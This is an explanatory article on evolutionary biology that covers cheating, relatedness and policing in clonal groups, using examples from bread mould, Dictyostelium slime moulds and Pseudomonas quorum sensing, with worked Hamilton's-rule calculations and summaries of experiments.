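# Cheating, conflict and policing within clonal and highly related groups

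## Why identical units should cooperate, and how conflict returns

A clone is a lineage that descends from one ancestor without sex, so its members are genetically identical except for new mutations. The cells of an animal's body form a clone, and the amoebae that gather into the fruiting body of a slime mould usually do too. In a few species of ants and bees, workers can lay unfertilised eggs that grow into near-copies of themselves. Cooperation in such groups can be so extreme that many members never reproduce and some die so that others can. Evolutionary theory explains this cooperation by the members' genetic identity. Yet clonal groups keep producing members, such as cancer cells, that take the group's benefits and leave the burdens to the rest.

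### Cooperation, altruism and cheating in a bread mould

The bread mould *Neurospora crassa* grows as fine threads that branch and fuse into a network. The network takes up food, and some of its nuclei later end up in spores and found new colonies. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen, 2016) treats the nuclei as the units that cooperate, because they can move freely through parts of the network. On this view, the threads are a public good, a product that uses its maker's resources and benefits everyone nearby, including those who make none.

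The usual definitions come from *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007). Cooperation is behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. Elephant dung feeds beetles, but dropping it isn't cooperation, because elephants did not evolve to feed beetles. Altruism is the narrower case in which the behaviour reduces the actor's lifetime number of offspring and increases the recipient's. A cheater gains from a group's cooperation while contributing less than its share. In the mould, a cheater would be a nucleus whose genes make it contribute less to threads and more to getting itself into spores.

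None of this implies intent. Strassmann and Queller (2011), in *Evolution of Cooperation and Control of Cheating in a Social Microbe*, reserve "cheating" for cases where the biology sets up an expectation of cooperation that one party fails to meet. By this definition, a lion that eats a gazelle exploits it but does not cheat it, because there was no expectation that the two would cooperate.

### Hamilton's rule and the meaning of relatedness

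Why would a nucleus, a cell or an ant ever evolve to give up offspring for another? The standard answer is a condition that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. A costly act of help can spread when

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them. Jahan, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Group Maintenance in Aggregative Multicellularity*, use the rule to explain why body cells give up reproduction altogether: they descend from one fertilised egg, r between them is 1, and the help pays as soon as the total benefit exceeds the total cost.

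Relatedness here is a statistical quantity. It measures how much more likely than a random member of the population a partner is to carry the same gene variant. Gilbert, Foster and colleagues (2007), in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*, write it as

r = (p_y − p)/(1 − p)

where p_y is the frequency of the variant among an individual's groupmates and p is its frequency in the whole population. If a fifth of the population carries a variant and three fifths of a carrier's groupmates do, r is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. If the groupmates are no different from the population at large, r is 0. If all of them carry it, r is 1.

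A little bookkeeping shows why this is the right measure. Suppose a variant makes its bearer give up c offspring so that a groupmate has b more. All of the lost offspring would have carried the variant. Of the groupmate's extra offspring, a share p_y carry it. The population can't grow without limit, so the b − c additional offspring displace the same number of random individuals, and a share p of those carried the variant too. The variant's net change in copies is therefore

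b·p_y − c − (b − c)·p

which rearranges to b(p_y − p) − c(1 − p). Dividing by (1 − p) gives rb − c, and the variant spreads when that is positive.

When p_y is 1, the net change becomes (b − c)(1 − p). Identical units should cooperate entirely because an offspring of the partner then counts as much as an offspring of the helper. At r = 0.5, the value for full siblings, selection favours giving up one offspring only if the sibling gains more than two. At r = 1, selection favours it if the partner gains more than one, whether or not the helper has any offspring left.

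### A public good shared by ten

Most of the cases in biology involve a good that a whole group shares. dos Santos, Ghoul and West (2018), in *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture*, give Hamilton's rule for that situation. In a group of N members, each contributor pays c and creates a benefit b, which all N members share equally. Contributing spreads when

r(N − 1)b/N > c − b/N

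The left side is the benefit to the other members, weighted by relatedness. The right side is the contributor's cost minus the share of its own contribution that it gets back.

For example, in a group of ten where each member starts with 10 offspring, a member that contributes gives up 1 offspring and adds 5 to the group, shared equally. Each contribution therefore gives every member, including the contributor, half an offspring.

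| Cheaters in the group | Offspring of each cheater | Offspring of each cooperator | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 14 | 140 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 13.5 | 136 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | 132 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 120 |
| 10 | 10 | – | 100 |

In every mixed group, a cheater has one more offspring than each cooperator, so selection within groups always favours cheating. But each cheater also lowers the group's total by 4 offspring. Groups made only of cheaters produce 100 offspring, while groups made only of cooperators produce 140, so selection between groups favours cooperation.

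Whether cheaters or cooperators win depends on how they are grouped. If a population is half cheaters and half cooperators, and every group contains five of each, cheaters average 12.5 offspring and cooperators 11.5, so cheating spreads. If the same individuals live in groups of only one type, cheaters average 10 and cooperators 14, so cooperation spreads. The population produces the same number of offspring in both cases.

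By the formula, the turning point in this example is r = 1/9, and the table shows why. A lone cheater among nine cooperators has 14.5 offspring, half an offspring more than a member of an all-cooperator group. If one of its nine groupmates is also a cheater, it has 14, the same as a member of an all-cooperator group. So when cheaters are rare, they can spread only if they have, on average, fewer than one other cheater in their group.

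Some biologists describe all this as group selection and others as kin selection. Both accounts agree that altruism in the strict sense requires altruists to be together more often than they would be by chance, as *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* sets out. West and colleagues also warn about the word "altruism". If the benefit in the example were 15, each contributor would get 1.5 back for its cost of 1. A cheater would still outdo its groupmates, but it would have fewer offspring than if it had contributed. Contributing would therefore be in each member's own interest, and relatedness wouldn't be needed to explain it.

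Two assumptions matter later. The first is that all offspring leave and compete across the whole population. If they stay and compete with their neighbours for the same places, some of the benefit to relatives comes at the expense of other relatives, which makes cooperation less favourable. The second is that the good increases linearly with the number of contributors, which produces a sharp threshold. Liu, West and Wild, in *The evolution of manipulative cheating*, start from a different standard model, in which each member divides its effort between the group's output and its own share of that output. In the simplest version of that model, the selfish share of effort evolves to 1 − R, where R is the average relatedness across the whole group, including the individual itself. Selfishness therefore disappears at R = 1, but even a small drop in relatedness brings back some conflict. At R =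 0.9, a tenth of the effort is selfish.

### Relatedness at the gene that causes the cheating

The r = 1 that seems to rule out cheaters in a clone usually describes the genome as a whole, while p and p_y in the formula refer to one particular gene variant. West and colleagues note that biologists have used relatedness in both senses, and that the difference rarely matters because common ancestry makes relatives similar at all their genes together. The difference matters a great deal, however, when a new mutation arises in a clone.

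Suppose one cell in a group of ten clonal cells mutates and stops contributing. Bacteria of the genus *Myxococcus*, which build fruiting bodies much as slime moulds do, have a genome of more than nine million DNA letters (Kraemer and Velicer, 2011, *Endemic Social Diversity Within Natural Kin Groups of a Cooperative Bacterium*). A mutant that differs from its groupmates in one letter matches them at all the others, so it would pass as a clonemate in any test of overall similarity. But none of the other nine cells carries its variant of the gene that makes it cheat. Both p_y and p are practically zero, and so is r, which means the mutant is effectively unrelated to its groupmates at that gene. It has the 14.5 offspring of the lone cheater in the table.

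When a variant is rare, p is close to zero and the formula reduces to r = p_y. As Gilbert and colleagues point out, a rare cheater's relatedness is then the frequency of cheaters in its group. Starting each new group from one cell protects a clone, because the mutant's descendants then live only with each other. Their relatedness at the cheating gene rises from about 0 to 1, and they have 10 offspring each, compared with 14 for cooperators. According to Jahan and colleagues, a new cheater can benefit for at most one generation. If new groups instead start from a few cells of the old one, mixed groups persist, and the cheater may keep benefiting for a long time.

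Relatedness can also be higher at a single gene than across the rest of the genome. Bacteria pass each other small rings of DNA called plasmids, some of which carry genes for public goods. In *Relatedness, time and bacteria*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch describes how such a plasmid turns a neighbouring free-rider into a producer. The two cells are then related at the gene for the public good, however different the rest of their DNA is.

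Bastiaans and colleagues ran a direct experiment on cheaters that arise inside a clone, using bread mould. They started eight cultures from a single spore of an ordinary strain and eight more from a single spore of a mutant strain whose threads cannot fuse, so all sixteen began as clones. Twice a week they moved one per cent of the spores to fresh medium, for 31 transfers, or roughly 205 generations of nuclei. In the ordinary strain, the young colonies fused, so all the nuclei in a tube shared one network and a nucleus could live off threads that others had built. In the mutant strain, each colony had to live on its own threads.

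Spore production fell in all eight fusing cultures, on average to a third of its original level, and didn't change significantly in the eight that could not fuse. Every fusing culture had come to contain cheaters, which made few spores when they grew alone but did well in competition with the original strain. When the researchers crossed typical cheaters back to that strain, half the progeny cheated, the ratio expected from a change in a single gene. No outside strain had entered the cultures, so their "low relatedness" came entirely from new mutations, which fusion then allowed to stay mixed with cooperators. Every nucleus had also passed through a single spore at each transfer, but this did not stop cheaters from spreading, because the colonies merged again straight afterwards.

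However, low-yielding types also turned up in three of the cultures that could not fuse, and in one of them they made up nearly half the colonies. Bastiaans and colleagues suspect that these types lived on enzymes or cell contents that leaked from their neighbours, but they did not test whether the types gained in competition.

### Two routes into a clone

Mutation can thus introduce conflict into a clone at any cell division, which is how cancer starts. Mutation also seems to account for most of the variety within wild *Myxococcus* groups. Jahan and colleagues describe a study that sequenced 120 isolates from six natural fruiting bodies and found only a few differences within each body, all traceable to a recent common ancestor.

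The other way conflict returns is through mixing with outsiders. Slime-mould amoebae from different clones can crawl into the same aggregate, fungal colonies can fuse, and a foreign worker can enter a bee colony. The result is a chimera, a group or body made of cells from two or more clones, or the equivalent in an insect society.

The two routes tend to introduce different kinds of cheater. A mutation often breaks something and may produce an obligate cheater, which cannot perform the cooperative task even when alone. An outsider comes from a lineage that has been surviving on its own, so it is more likely to be a facultative cheater, which exploits others in mixed groups but cooperates normally among its own kind. Relatedness therefore affects the two kinds differently. Obligate cheaters that end up together have only 10 offspring each (the bottom row of the table), while facultative cheaters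 that end up together start contributing and have 14 each (the top row). High relatedness deprives facultative cheaters of victims, as Jahan and colleagues explain, but adds no further penalty.

Four kinds of restraint act against both:

- Limited movement, or the ability to recognise kin, keeps relatives together, so that a cheater mostly meets copies of itself and finds few cooperators to exploit.
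- A group that restarts from one cell confines a new cheater's profit to the group in which it arose, provided that the new groups do not then merge.
- Cheating can carry a private cost, because the gene or switch that a cheater has lost also did something the cheater needed for itself; in the ten-member example, a private loss of more than half an offspring would wipe out even a lone cheater's gain.
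- Under policing, other members of the group stop, undo or punish the selfish act, so that cheating stops paying even for a cheater with cooperators all around it.

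## Slime moulds: cheater strains and the protection of a single-cell start

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a cellular slime mould, lives in soil and leaf litter. Its multicellular body forms when thousands of separate amoebae crawl together, rather than growing from one fertilised egg as an animal's does, so the cells may not all belong to the same clone. Researchers can mix clones in any proportion and see which ones end up in the parts that reproduce.

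### From solitary amoebae to stalk and spores

For most of its life each amoeba lives alone, eating bacteria and dividing in two. Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* describes what happens when the bacteria run low. Starving amoebae release a chemical signal, which others follow to its source, forming a mound of 10,000 cells or more. The mound lengthens, topples over and becomes a slug a few millimetres long, which crawls towards light and warmth. At a suitable spot the slug stops and stands up. The cells at its front, about a fifth of the total (Gilbert and colleagues put it at about a quarter), build a stalk and die in it. The rest flow up the stalk and turn into hardy spores, which sit in a ball at the top.

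The benefits of the fruiting body, which consists of a stalk and spores, are fairly well established. Medina, Shreenidhi and colleagues report in *Cooperation and conflict in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum* that a slug can cross gaps in the soil that single amoebae cannot, and that spores survive cold, drought and passage through an animal's gut. In the laboratory, fruit flies dispersed spores better from standing fruiting bodies than from ones researchers had knocked over.

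A clone of 100 cells developing alone could form 100 spores on the ground, or 80 spores raised on a stalk made of the other 20 cells, which die. The stalk benefits the clone if a raised spore's expected reproductive success is more than 1.25 times that of a spore on the ground. In a chimera the calculation changes, because a clone can have its spores lifted by a stalk made of the other clone's cells without losing any of its own.

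### How an amoeba can cheat

A clone cheats, in the usual definition for this species, when it supplies less than its share of the stalk and so gets more than its share of the spores. If two clones go in at 50:50 and the spores come out at 60:40, the clone with 60 has cheated. This can happen in many ways. A mutation might make an adhesion molecule less sticky, for example, so that the cell slides to the back of the slug, where the spores form. (A cell that is too slippery falls off the slug altogether.)

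Medina and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a facultative cheater, which fruits normally when alone, can exploit a partner. Suppose two clones each turn 80 per cent of their cells into spores when alone. In a mixture, a self-promoting cheater raises its own figure to 90 per cent, while a coercive cheater stays at 80 but reduces its partner's figure to 70. "Fixed" cheaters behave the same way with any partner and gain an advantage only because their partner invests more in stalk.

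Facultative cheating seems easy to produce by mutation. The review describes a screen in which researchers disrupted genes at random, put the mutants through several rounds of spore production, and discarded any that could not fruit alone. They found 167 candidate genes whose loss made a mutant more common. Of the 31 mutants they confirmed and studied further, 45 per cent produced spores about as efficiently as the ordinary strain when each was grown alone. One mutant, *chtB*, produces nearly 60 per cent of the spores in an equal mixture and has no known defect.

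Only obligate cheaters, which cannot fruit properly without another strain to exploit, threaten the fruiting body. If such a strain took over the whole species, there would be no stalks and few or no spores.

Wild clones exploit each other when researchers put them together. In *Altruism and social cheating in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum* (2000), Strassmann, Zhu and Queller mixed clones from a single field population and used genetic markers to trace which cells became spores. The clones mixed readily, and half of the mixtures had a clear cheater and victim. This raises the question of why wild amoebae still make stalks.

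### Relatedness in wild fruiting bodies

High relatedness would explain it, but nobody had measured relatedness inside wild fruiting bodies until 2007, when Gilbert and colleagues did so, mainly with fruiting bodies that grew on deer dung from a field station in Virginia. They analysed 88 whole fruiting bodies from 25 dung piles, using three stretches of DNA so variable that two random clones match at all three only once in 200 times. Sixty-eight of the bodies (77 per cent) contained a single clone and 20 (23 per cent) were chimeras.

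This method doesn't measure how many cells each clone contributed, so the researchers assumed that each chimera contained as many clones as the markers allowed, in equal shares. Both assumptions lower the estimate, which was still 0.86.

To measure relatedness directly, they grew 1,039 spores one by one, about 14 from each of 75 further fruiting bodies. Sixty-nine bodies yielded one clone and six yielded two or three. Average relatedness was 0.975 overall and 0.68 within the six chimeras. A sample of 14 spores would miss a clone that made up 5% of the body about half the time, which may partly explain why they found fewer chimeras in this set. For comparison, an earlier study had estimated relatedness at 0.52 among amoebae from the same 0.2-gram soil sample.

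### What a cheater can afford to lose

Gilbert and colleagues turned these figures into a limit on cheating. Take a rare cheater whose cells never become stalk in a chimera. An ordinary cell has a 75 per cent chance of becoming a spore, if the stalk takes a quarter of the cells. Let c be the share of fruiting bodies that are clonal. In those, the cheater has no victims and loses a fraction k of the normal output. In the remaining 1 − c it shares the body with others and all its cells become spores. It spreads if

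0.75c(1 − k) + (1 − c) > 0.75

which rearranges to

k < (1 − c)/(3c)

If 77 per cent of bodies are clonal (c = 0.77), the limit is 0.23/2.31, or about 10 per cent. Of 100 cheater cells that lose exactly that much, the 77 in clonal bodies leave 52 spores and the 23 in chimeras leave 23, for a total of 75, the same as 100 ordinary cells. If 92 per cent of bodies are clonal, the limit drops to about 3 per cent. Gilbert and colleagues give a more cautious limit of 16.6 per cent because they set c at about two thirds, the lower end of the confidence interval around the 77 per cent.

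A cheater that makes spores normally when alone passes this test at any value of c below 1. A cheater that makes no spores alone (k = 1) would pass only if more than three quarters of its cells were in chimeras. High relatedness therefore removes destructive cheaters but not harmless ones.

The formula favours the cheater by assuming that a chimera containing cheaters works as well as any other fruiting body. Medina, Larsen and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater*. They mixed a wild clone with an obligate cheater that had evolved from it in the laboratory, at seven proportions from no cheaters to all cheaters, and measured the stalks. On the fitted line, a pure wild-type stalk was about 1.6 millimetres tall, and height fell by 0.134 millimetres with each additional 10 per cent of cheaters because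 the cooperators did not make up the shortfall.

The steady decline in stalk length also fits self-promotion better than coercion. A fully coercive cheater would force its partners into the stalk, so stalks should have kept their full length until cheaters made up about 80 per cent of the mixture. Instead, they shortened as soon as the proportion of cheaters began to rise.

It is less clear how much a shorter stalk reduces dispersal in nature. The researchers did not test dispersal, and the fly experiments compared standing fruiting bodies with flattened ones. But the effect would not need to be large to matter. In the formula, a 25 per cent loss of dispersal success in chimeras would cancel everything the cheater gains there. This loss does not show up in laboratory evolution, because people carry the spores from dish to dish.

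### A mutant that cannot fruit alone

The best-studied obligate cheater lacks the gene *fbxA*, which normally helps break down an enzyme important in development. Gilbert and colleagues mixed this mutant with the ordinary laboratory strain at 5, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the cells. In every mixture, the mutant's share of the spores exceeded its share of the cells. The two strains grew equally fast as single amoebae, so the gain came from the social stage. But groups with more mutants made fewer spores, and mutants alone made few or none.

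At zero relatedness, where every group has the same composition, the mutant would spread to at least 75 per cent of the population, the highest share tested, and spore production would fall as it spread.

The researchers calculated the relatedness (r) above which the mutant stops spreading. They multiplied its advantage within each mixture by the mixture's total output, and compared the result with the output of a group of ordinary cells. Because a rare cheater's relatedness equals its frequency in the group, each mixture corresponds to one value of r. The mutant did better than the ordinary cells only when r was below about 0.25. An earlier study found a larger cheating advantage for the same mutant, but even that would not let it invade at the relatedness of wild fruiting bodies.

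If this reasoning holds outside the laboratory, wild fruiting bodies should contain no such mutants. Ordinary soil surveys often miss them because colonies that fail to fruit do not look like slime moulds, so collectors discard them. Gilbert and colleagues therefore grew 3,316 spores from 95 wild fruiting bodies separately, and all of them developed normally.

That is good evidence against common obligate cheaters but weaker evidence against rare ones. Spores from one fruiting body aren't independent samples, so it is safer to treat the sample size as 95 bodies, and finding no cheaters in that many is still compatible with their presence in about 3 per cent of bodies. Cheaters could also exist in the soil without getting into fruiting bodies, although then they would not be cheating successfully.

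### What keeps relatives together

Much of the high relatedness may come simply from the distance between spores. Medina and colleagues note in their review that if single spores land a few millimetres apart and each grows into a patch, most fruiting bodies will be clonal. Clones can also separate into sectors as a mixed patch grows outwards.

Recognition between clones also gives some protection against cheaters. Two neighbouring genes, *tgrB1* and *tgrC1*, encode cell-surface proteins that bind to each other, one as a receptor and the other as the signal it detects. Both genes vary more between clones than almost any other gene in the species. Cells with sufficiently different versions aggregate together at first, then separate into clumps and often into different slugs. In laboratory mixtures, this can keep an obligate cheater with an incompatible version out of the fruiting body. But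 recognition alone can't account for the relatedness measured in wild fruiting bodies. When researchers mixed clones that lived side by side in nature, sorting raised relatedness only slightly, and fewer of the resulting fruiting bodies were clonal than in the wild.

Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, showed that the receptor also influences which cells die. (A greenbeard gene makes its bearers display a signal, recognise it in others and help those who have it.) They mixed ordinary cells with an equal number of mutants whose receptor is always switched on. The mutants gathered in the regions that form the stalk, and the ordinary cells made about 24 per cent more spores than they did alone. Surprisingly, the mutants' own spore count did not fall significantly.

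Deleting the receptor had the opposite effect. Seven million deletion mutant cells made fewer than 200,000 spores when alone. In a half-and-half mixture, the mutants made 1.4 million spores, while their partners' output fell by 24 per cent. The mutants still produced less than half of the spores, so they were not cheaters by the usual definition. Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues call them partial obligate cheaters because they exploit their partners and can hardly reproduce without them.

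These mutants could exploit only cells with the same version of *tgrC1*, the gene for the signal. This protects a clone against foreign cheaters but not against cheaters that arise within it, because a cell that loses its receptor by mutation still displays the matching signal, and its clonemates let it join the group.

Recognition can be much harsher in *Myxococcus* and its relatives, bacteria that build similar fruiting bodies and often kill cells of other strains. *Aggregative chimeric multicellularity in the absence of lethal kin discrimination* describes one pair of strains in which, when killing was possible, one strain dominated and nearly all fruiting bodies were clonal. When researchers disabled the killing, the two built mixed fruiting bodies that produced viable spores of both, although the strains drifted into separate regions over several days.

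### Thirty rounds of mixing

In 2011, Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, working with Strassmann, Queller and others, published an experiment on what happens when relatives are not kept together. She started 24 lines from one clone. In each round, about a million spores hatched, and the cells ate, multiplied and formed fruiting bodies. She then collected and mixed the new spores and plated about a million of them to start the next round. The lines went through some 30 rounds, or about 290 cell generations.

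Although each line had begun as a clone, the mixing kept relatedness at any new cheating gene close to zero.

At the end, the team mixed each line with the ancestor and counted spores. Strassmann and Queller report significant cheating in 18 of the 24 lines in *Challenges in multicellularity solvable with studies of social amoebae*. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, who later sequenced the lines, count 19 in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (2023). On average, 31 per cent of the clones in a line could no longer form fruiting bodies, and in one line the figure reached 69 per cent.

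Compounding can produce such numbers. A cell that always becomes a spore leaves one spore, while an ordinary cell leaves 0.8 on average, so the share of such cells grows by up to a quarter each round while they are rare. At that rate, their share would increase about a thousandfold over 31 rounds.

The non-fruiting mutants might instead have spread because they fed or grew better as single cells. Sequencing at first made this more plausible. Walker and colleagues found 38 single-letter changes in 29 genes. Twenty-eight of the genes had one each, but *grlG* had ten, plus five larger changes. Repeated independent mutations in one gene are a strong sign that selection favoured losing it, and earlier work had suggested that *grlG* helps amoebae detect bacteria. But in a parallel experiment where the amoebae never reached the multicellular stage, non-fruiting mutants hardly increased. Their advantage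 must therefore have come mainly from the social stage, most likely through cheating.

Cooperators can also evolve resistance to cheaters. Medina and colleagues' review describes tests of obligate cheaters against their ancestors and against cooperators from the same evolved populations. The cooperators that had evolved alongside the cheaters resisted them without cheating in return.

### Why a single-cell start is enough

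In the 2011 study, the team also tested how often mutation produces an obligate cheater. They kept 90 lines and, at every transfer, picked one amoeba at random to found each line's next colony. The amoebae had no chance to form fruiting bodies during this time, so selection could not remove mutants that had lost the ability. After almost 1,000 generations, all 90 lines could still fruit.

Observing no loss of fruiting in about 90,000 line-generations sets an upper limit on the rate of loss, though it does not prove that the rate is zero. If the chance of losing fruiting is u per generation, the chance of seeing no loss is (1 − u)^90,000, or roughly e^(−90,000u). This falls to 5 per cent when 90,000u is about 3, so u is below about one in 30,000 with 95 per cent confidence.

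A group that starts from one cooperative cell needs 17 doublings to reach about 130,000 cells. Even at the maximum mutation rate, 17 in 30,000 of those cells, or about one in 1,800, would be non-fruiting mutants. If these mutants cheated perfectly and increased their share by a quarter when the group fruited, about one spore in 1,400 would be a mutant.

If each spore founds its own group, one group in 1,400 consists entirely of mutants and leaves few or no descendants, so the cheaters' gains never build up as they did in the mixed lines.

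Strassmann, Queller and their colleagues did a fuller calculation that allowed for selection within the group. They concluded that amoebae descended from one cell could divide for 100 generations or more before cheating became a problem. They imagined colonies the size of a fruit fly, a human, an elephant and a blue whale, and cheaters did not cause a collapse even in the whale-sized colony. A hundred doublings would make about 10^30 cells, far more than any animal has.

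But the whale-sized colony is still made of amoebae, which mutate very little. *The Rate and Effects of Spontaneous Mutation on Fitness Traits* estimates that single-letter DNA changes are perhaps a hundredth as frequent in them as in yeast. *Whole Genome Sequencing of Mutation Accumulation Lines Reveals a Low Mutation Rate* suggests that they may have evolved unusually good DNA repair because their natural surroundings damage DNA. A body whose cells mutate faster has a smaller safety margin against cheater mutants.

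The upper limit also applies only to the complete loss of fruiting. Mutations that cause facultative cheating could be much more common, as the 167 candidate genes suggest, and the 90 lines would not have revealed them.

The amoeba work did not include a stricter test, which would compare high- and low-relatedness lines side by side under selection in otherwise identical conditions. Bastiaans and colleagues designed their bread-mould experiment to make this comparison, and spore yield collapsed only in the cultures that could fuse. Further tests tied the cheating to fusion, because three evolved cheaters lost their advantage when mixed with a near-identical ancestor they could not fuse with. In fusing mixtures, the cheaters won mostly by reducing their partners' yield and only marginally by producing more spores themselves.

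However, cooperators survived in seven of the eight fusing cultures after ten more transfers. In one of these cultures, the cheater did well only when it was rare, so it could not take over.

The "coordination hypothesis" offers another explanation for why complex bodies start from one cell. It holds that development needs all cells to follow the same genetic instructions, so mixed bodies would work badly even if no cells cheated. Jahan, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the coordination hypothesis*, used amoebae that had evolved for 30 transfers without any social stage, and so could not have adapted to conflict with each other. They mixed these lines with their ancestors and, in some tests, with one another. Four measures of slug movement showed no harm from mixing, and spore production was higher than expected, but fewer cells both migrated and became spores. Poor coordination may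 therefore play some part, and this explanation is compatible with the one based on cheating.

### Do spore counts measure cheating in nature?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from counting spores in laboratory dishes, but a clone that makes more spores does not necessarily leave more offspring. Medina and colleagues' review describes a 2015 study by Wolf and colleagues, who found that clones that make more spores tend to make smaller ones, and that smaller spores are less viable. For example, if clone A makes 60 of every 100 spores and half of them survive, while clone B makes 40 and three quarters survive, each ends up with 30 live amoebae, so A's larger share of the spores gives it no advantage.

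Some starving amoebae never join the group. If food returns soon, these "loners" start dividing at once, while spores must first germinate. A clone that appears to be a victim of cheating may simply have left more cells outside the group.

Forget, Adiba and De Monte (2021), in *Social conflicts in Dictyostelium discoideum*, take the objection further. A cell's chance of becoming a spore depends on its genes, how well it has fed and how recently it divided. To the extent that feeding and timing decide the outcome, the winner's descendants do not inherit its success. Genetic advantages can also reverse when conditions such as temperature change. *Simulated Heat Waves Affect Cell Fate and Fitness in the Social Amoeba* found signs that heat-stressed amoebae are more likely to become stalk.

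In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer and colleagues (2010) let eight wild strains compete in twelve populations at high relatedness and twelve at low. Kin selection predicts that a strain that cheated the losers would win at low relatedness, but the winner did not cheat them. The experiment selected among existing wild strains, all presumably able to fruit, so it is more relevant to facultative and fixed cheating than to obligate cheater mutants.

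Medina and colleagues' review predates Forget and colleagues' paper but offers several replies. A 2017 study by Votaw and Ostrowski found no correlation between the number of spores a clone produces and their viability. Nobody knows how many loners there are in nature or how well they survive. If cheating were a laboratory artefact, the genes involved should look like any others in wild populations, but they don't. Variation in 160 candidate cheating genes fits selection that maintains both cheaters and cooperators. Another 79 genes, whose activity changes when clones mix, show faster adaptive evolution than the rest of the genome. Medina and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear why the two sets differ in this way.

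Forget and colleagues find the genetic evidence less convincing. Genes that matter only during the social stage face weaker selection, so they can accumulate changes without any conflict. When one reanalysis allowed for this, a difference between stalk and spore genes that had seemed to support kin selection disappeared. By their account, the reanalysis did not deal with the 79 genes specifically, but the same caution probably applies to them.

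It is therefore still unclear how much wild clones cheat each other. The case for obligate cheating is stronger. A mutant that makes no spores alone cannot compensate with larger or healthier ones, and in Walker and colleagues' comparison such mutants spread only when there was a social stage to exploit.

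## Slime moulds and Pseudomonas: when cheating carries a private cost

High relatedness protects slime moulds by leaving cheaters with few victims. But some mutants fail even when surrounded by victims, because the mutation that frees them from the shared task also damages a trait they need for themselves. Pleiotropy, in which one gene or regulatory switch affects several traits, can link a cooperative trait to a private one in this way.

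### A mutant that avoids the stalk and misses the spores

In 2004 Kevin Foster and colleagues proposed that pleiotropy protects cooperation, based on the *Dictyostelium* gene *dimA*. Scott (2022) summarises the case in *Cooperation loci are more pleiotropic than private loci*. Amoebae with a mutated *dimA* ignore the chemical signal that turns cells into stalk. When researchers mix these mutants with ordinary cells, the mutants are under-represented among the spores, even though ignoring the signal should make them over-represented.

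Pleiotropy at *dimA* blocks one way for cells to avoid becoming stalk, but the *fbxA* mutant and the cheaters from the random-disruption screen show that others remain. This pleiotropy can't be the main reason wild amoebae still make stalks. As dos Santos and colleagues point out, relatedness in wild fruiting bodies is high enough to explain that by itself.

### Shared and private goods under one switch

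Most of the later work uses *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects wounds and the lungs of ventilated patients. Its cells steadily release small signal molecules, which drift away in a sparse population but build up in a crowded one until they bind to receptor proteins that switch on many genes at once. Biologists call this quorum sensing. *P. aeruginosa* has two quorum-sensing circuits, and the receptor of the first, LasR, also activates the second, whose receptor is RhlR. The two circuits together control about 300 genes.

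Some of these genes encode proteases, enzymes that cells secrete to digest protein outside themselves. The fragments feed any cell nearby, so the proteases are a public good. Schuster, Sexton and Hense (2017), in *Why Quorum Sensing Controls Private Goods*, explain that it makes sense for cells to secrete proteases only at high density, because at low density most of the enzyme drifts away before it benefits any cell.

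Researchers can make growth depend on this public good by feeding the bacteria only casein, a milk protein. *Bacterial Quorum Sensing and Microbial Community Interactions* (Abisado, Benomar and colleagues, 2018) reports that mutants with a defective LasR then appear within 100 generations, usually through a change in a single DNA letter. These mutants are obligate cheaters on casein, because they can't grow on it by themselves. When mixed with cooperators, they multiply until they make up 25 to 50 per cent of the population.

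The same switch also controls private goods. One is Nuh, an enzyme between the cell's two membranes that splits adenosine, a building block of RNA, into pieces the cell can feed on. Quorum sensing raises Nuh production about fivefold, and LasR mutants grow poorly on adenosine.

### The adenosine experiment

Dandekar, Chugani and Greenberg (2012), in *Bacterial Quorum Sensing and Metabolic Incentives to Cooperate*, tested whether this private loss restrains cheaters. They repeatedly transferred populations of ordinary cells to fresh medium containing either casein alone or casein with adenosine. LasR mutants emerged on casein alone, as usual, but not when adenosine was present. The researchers concluded that private goods can prevent cheaters from ruining a population, and that this explains why a cooperative system controls private goods.

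Schuster and colleagues doubted both conclusions. They reasoned that the medium had contained so much adenosine that a fivefold difference in Nuh should hardly matter, because the cells could not take up the breakdown products any faster. They repeated the test with defined strains at the original concentrations of casein and adenosine, mixing ordinary cells with about 1 per cent of a mutant that lacked only the *lasR* gene. Neither strain gained on adenosine alone. The mutant increased on casein, and adding adenosine did not change that increase.

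They suggest that the original populations had simply switched to feeding mainly on adenosine. Ordinary *P. aeruginosa* needs about ten hours to double on adenosine, but Dandekar's cultures had evolved to grow much faster on it. Cells that live mainly on adenosine have little use for digested casein, so they gain less by cheating.

The original group then ran its own mixing experiment, described in *Dynamics of cheater invasion in a cooperating population of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Feng, Kostylev and colleagues, 2019). They started LasR mutants at 1 or 10 per cent in 0.75 per cent casein, with or without the same concentration of adenosine, and reported that adenosine stopped the mutants from invading. The two laboratories got opposite results from similar experiments, possibly because the effect depends on some detail of the strains or culture conditions, such as how well the cells had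 already adapted to adenosine.

Even if adenosine does restrain LasR mutants, it doesn't restrain every cheater. Making the signal molecule uses resources, and the signal can benefit neighbours. Mund, Diggle and Harrison (2017), in *The Fitness of Pseudomonas aeruginosa Quorum Sensing Signal Cheats*, studied *lasI* mutants, which make no signal but still respond to it. Signal from neighbouring cells switches on the mutants' private enzymes, so they lose nothing by not making it. When growth depended on such a private trait, these mutants outcompeted the cells that made the signal.

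To deter cheating, a private trait also has to be useful in the cheater's surroundings. In another bacterium, *Chromobacterium violaceum*, quorum sensing controls both a shared protease and a pump that expels antibiotics from the cell. Abisado and colleagues report that quorum-sensing mutants do not emerge when antibiotics are present. In nature, the antibiotics would have to come from other species.

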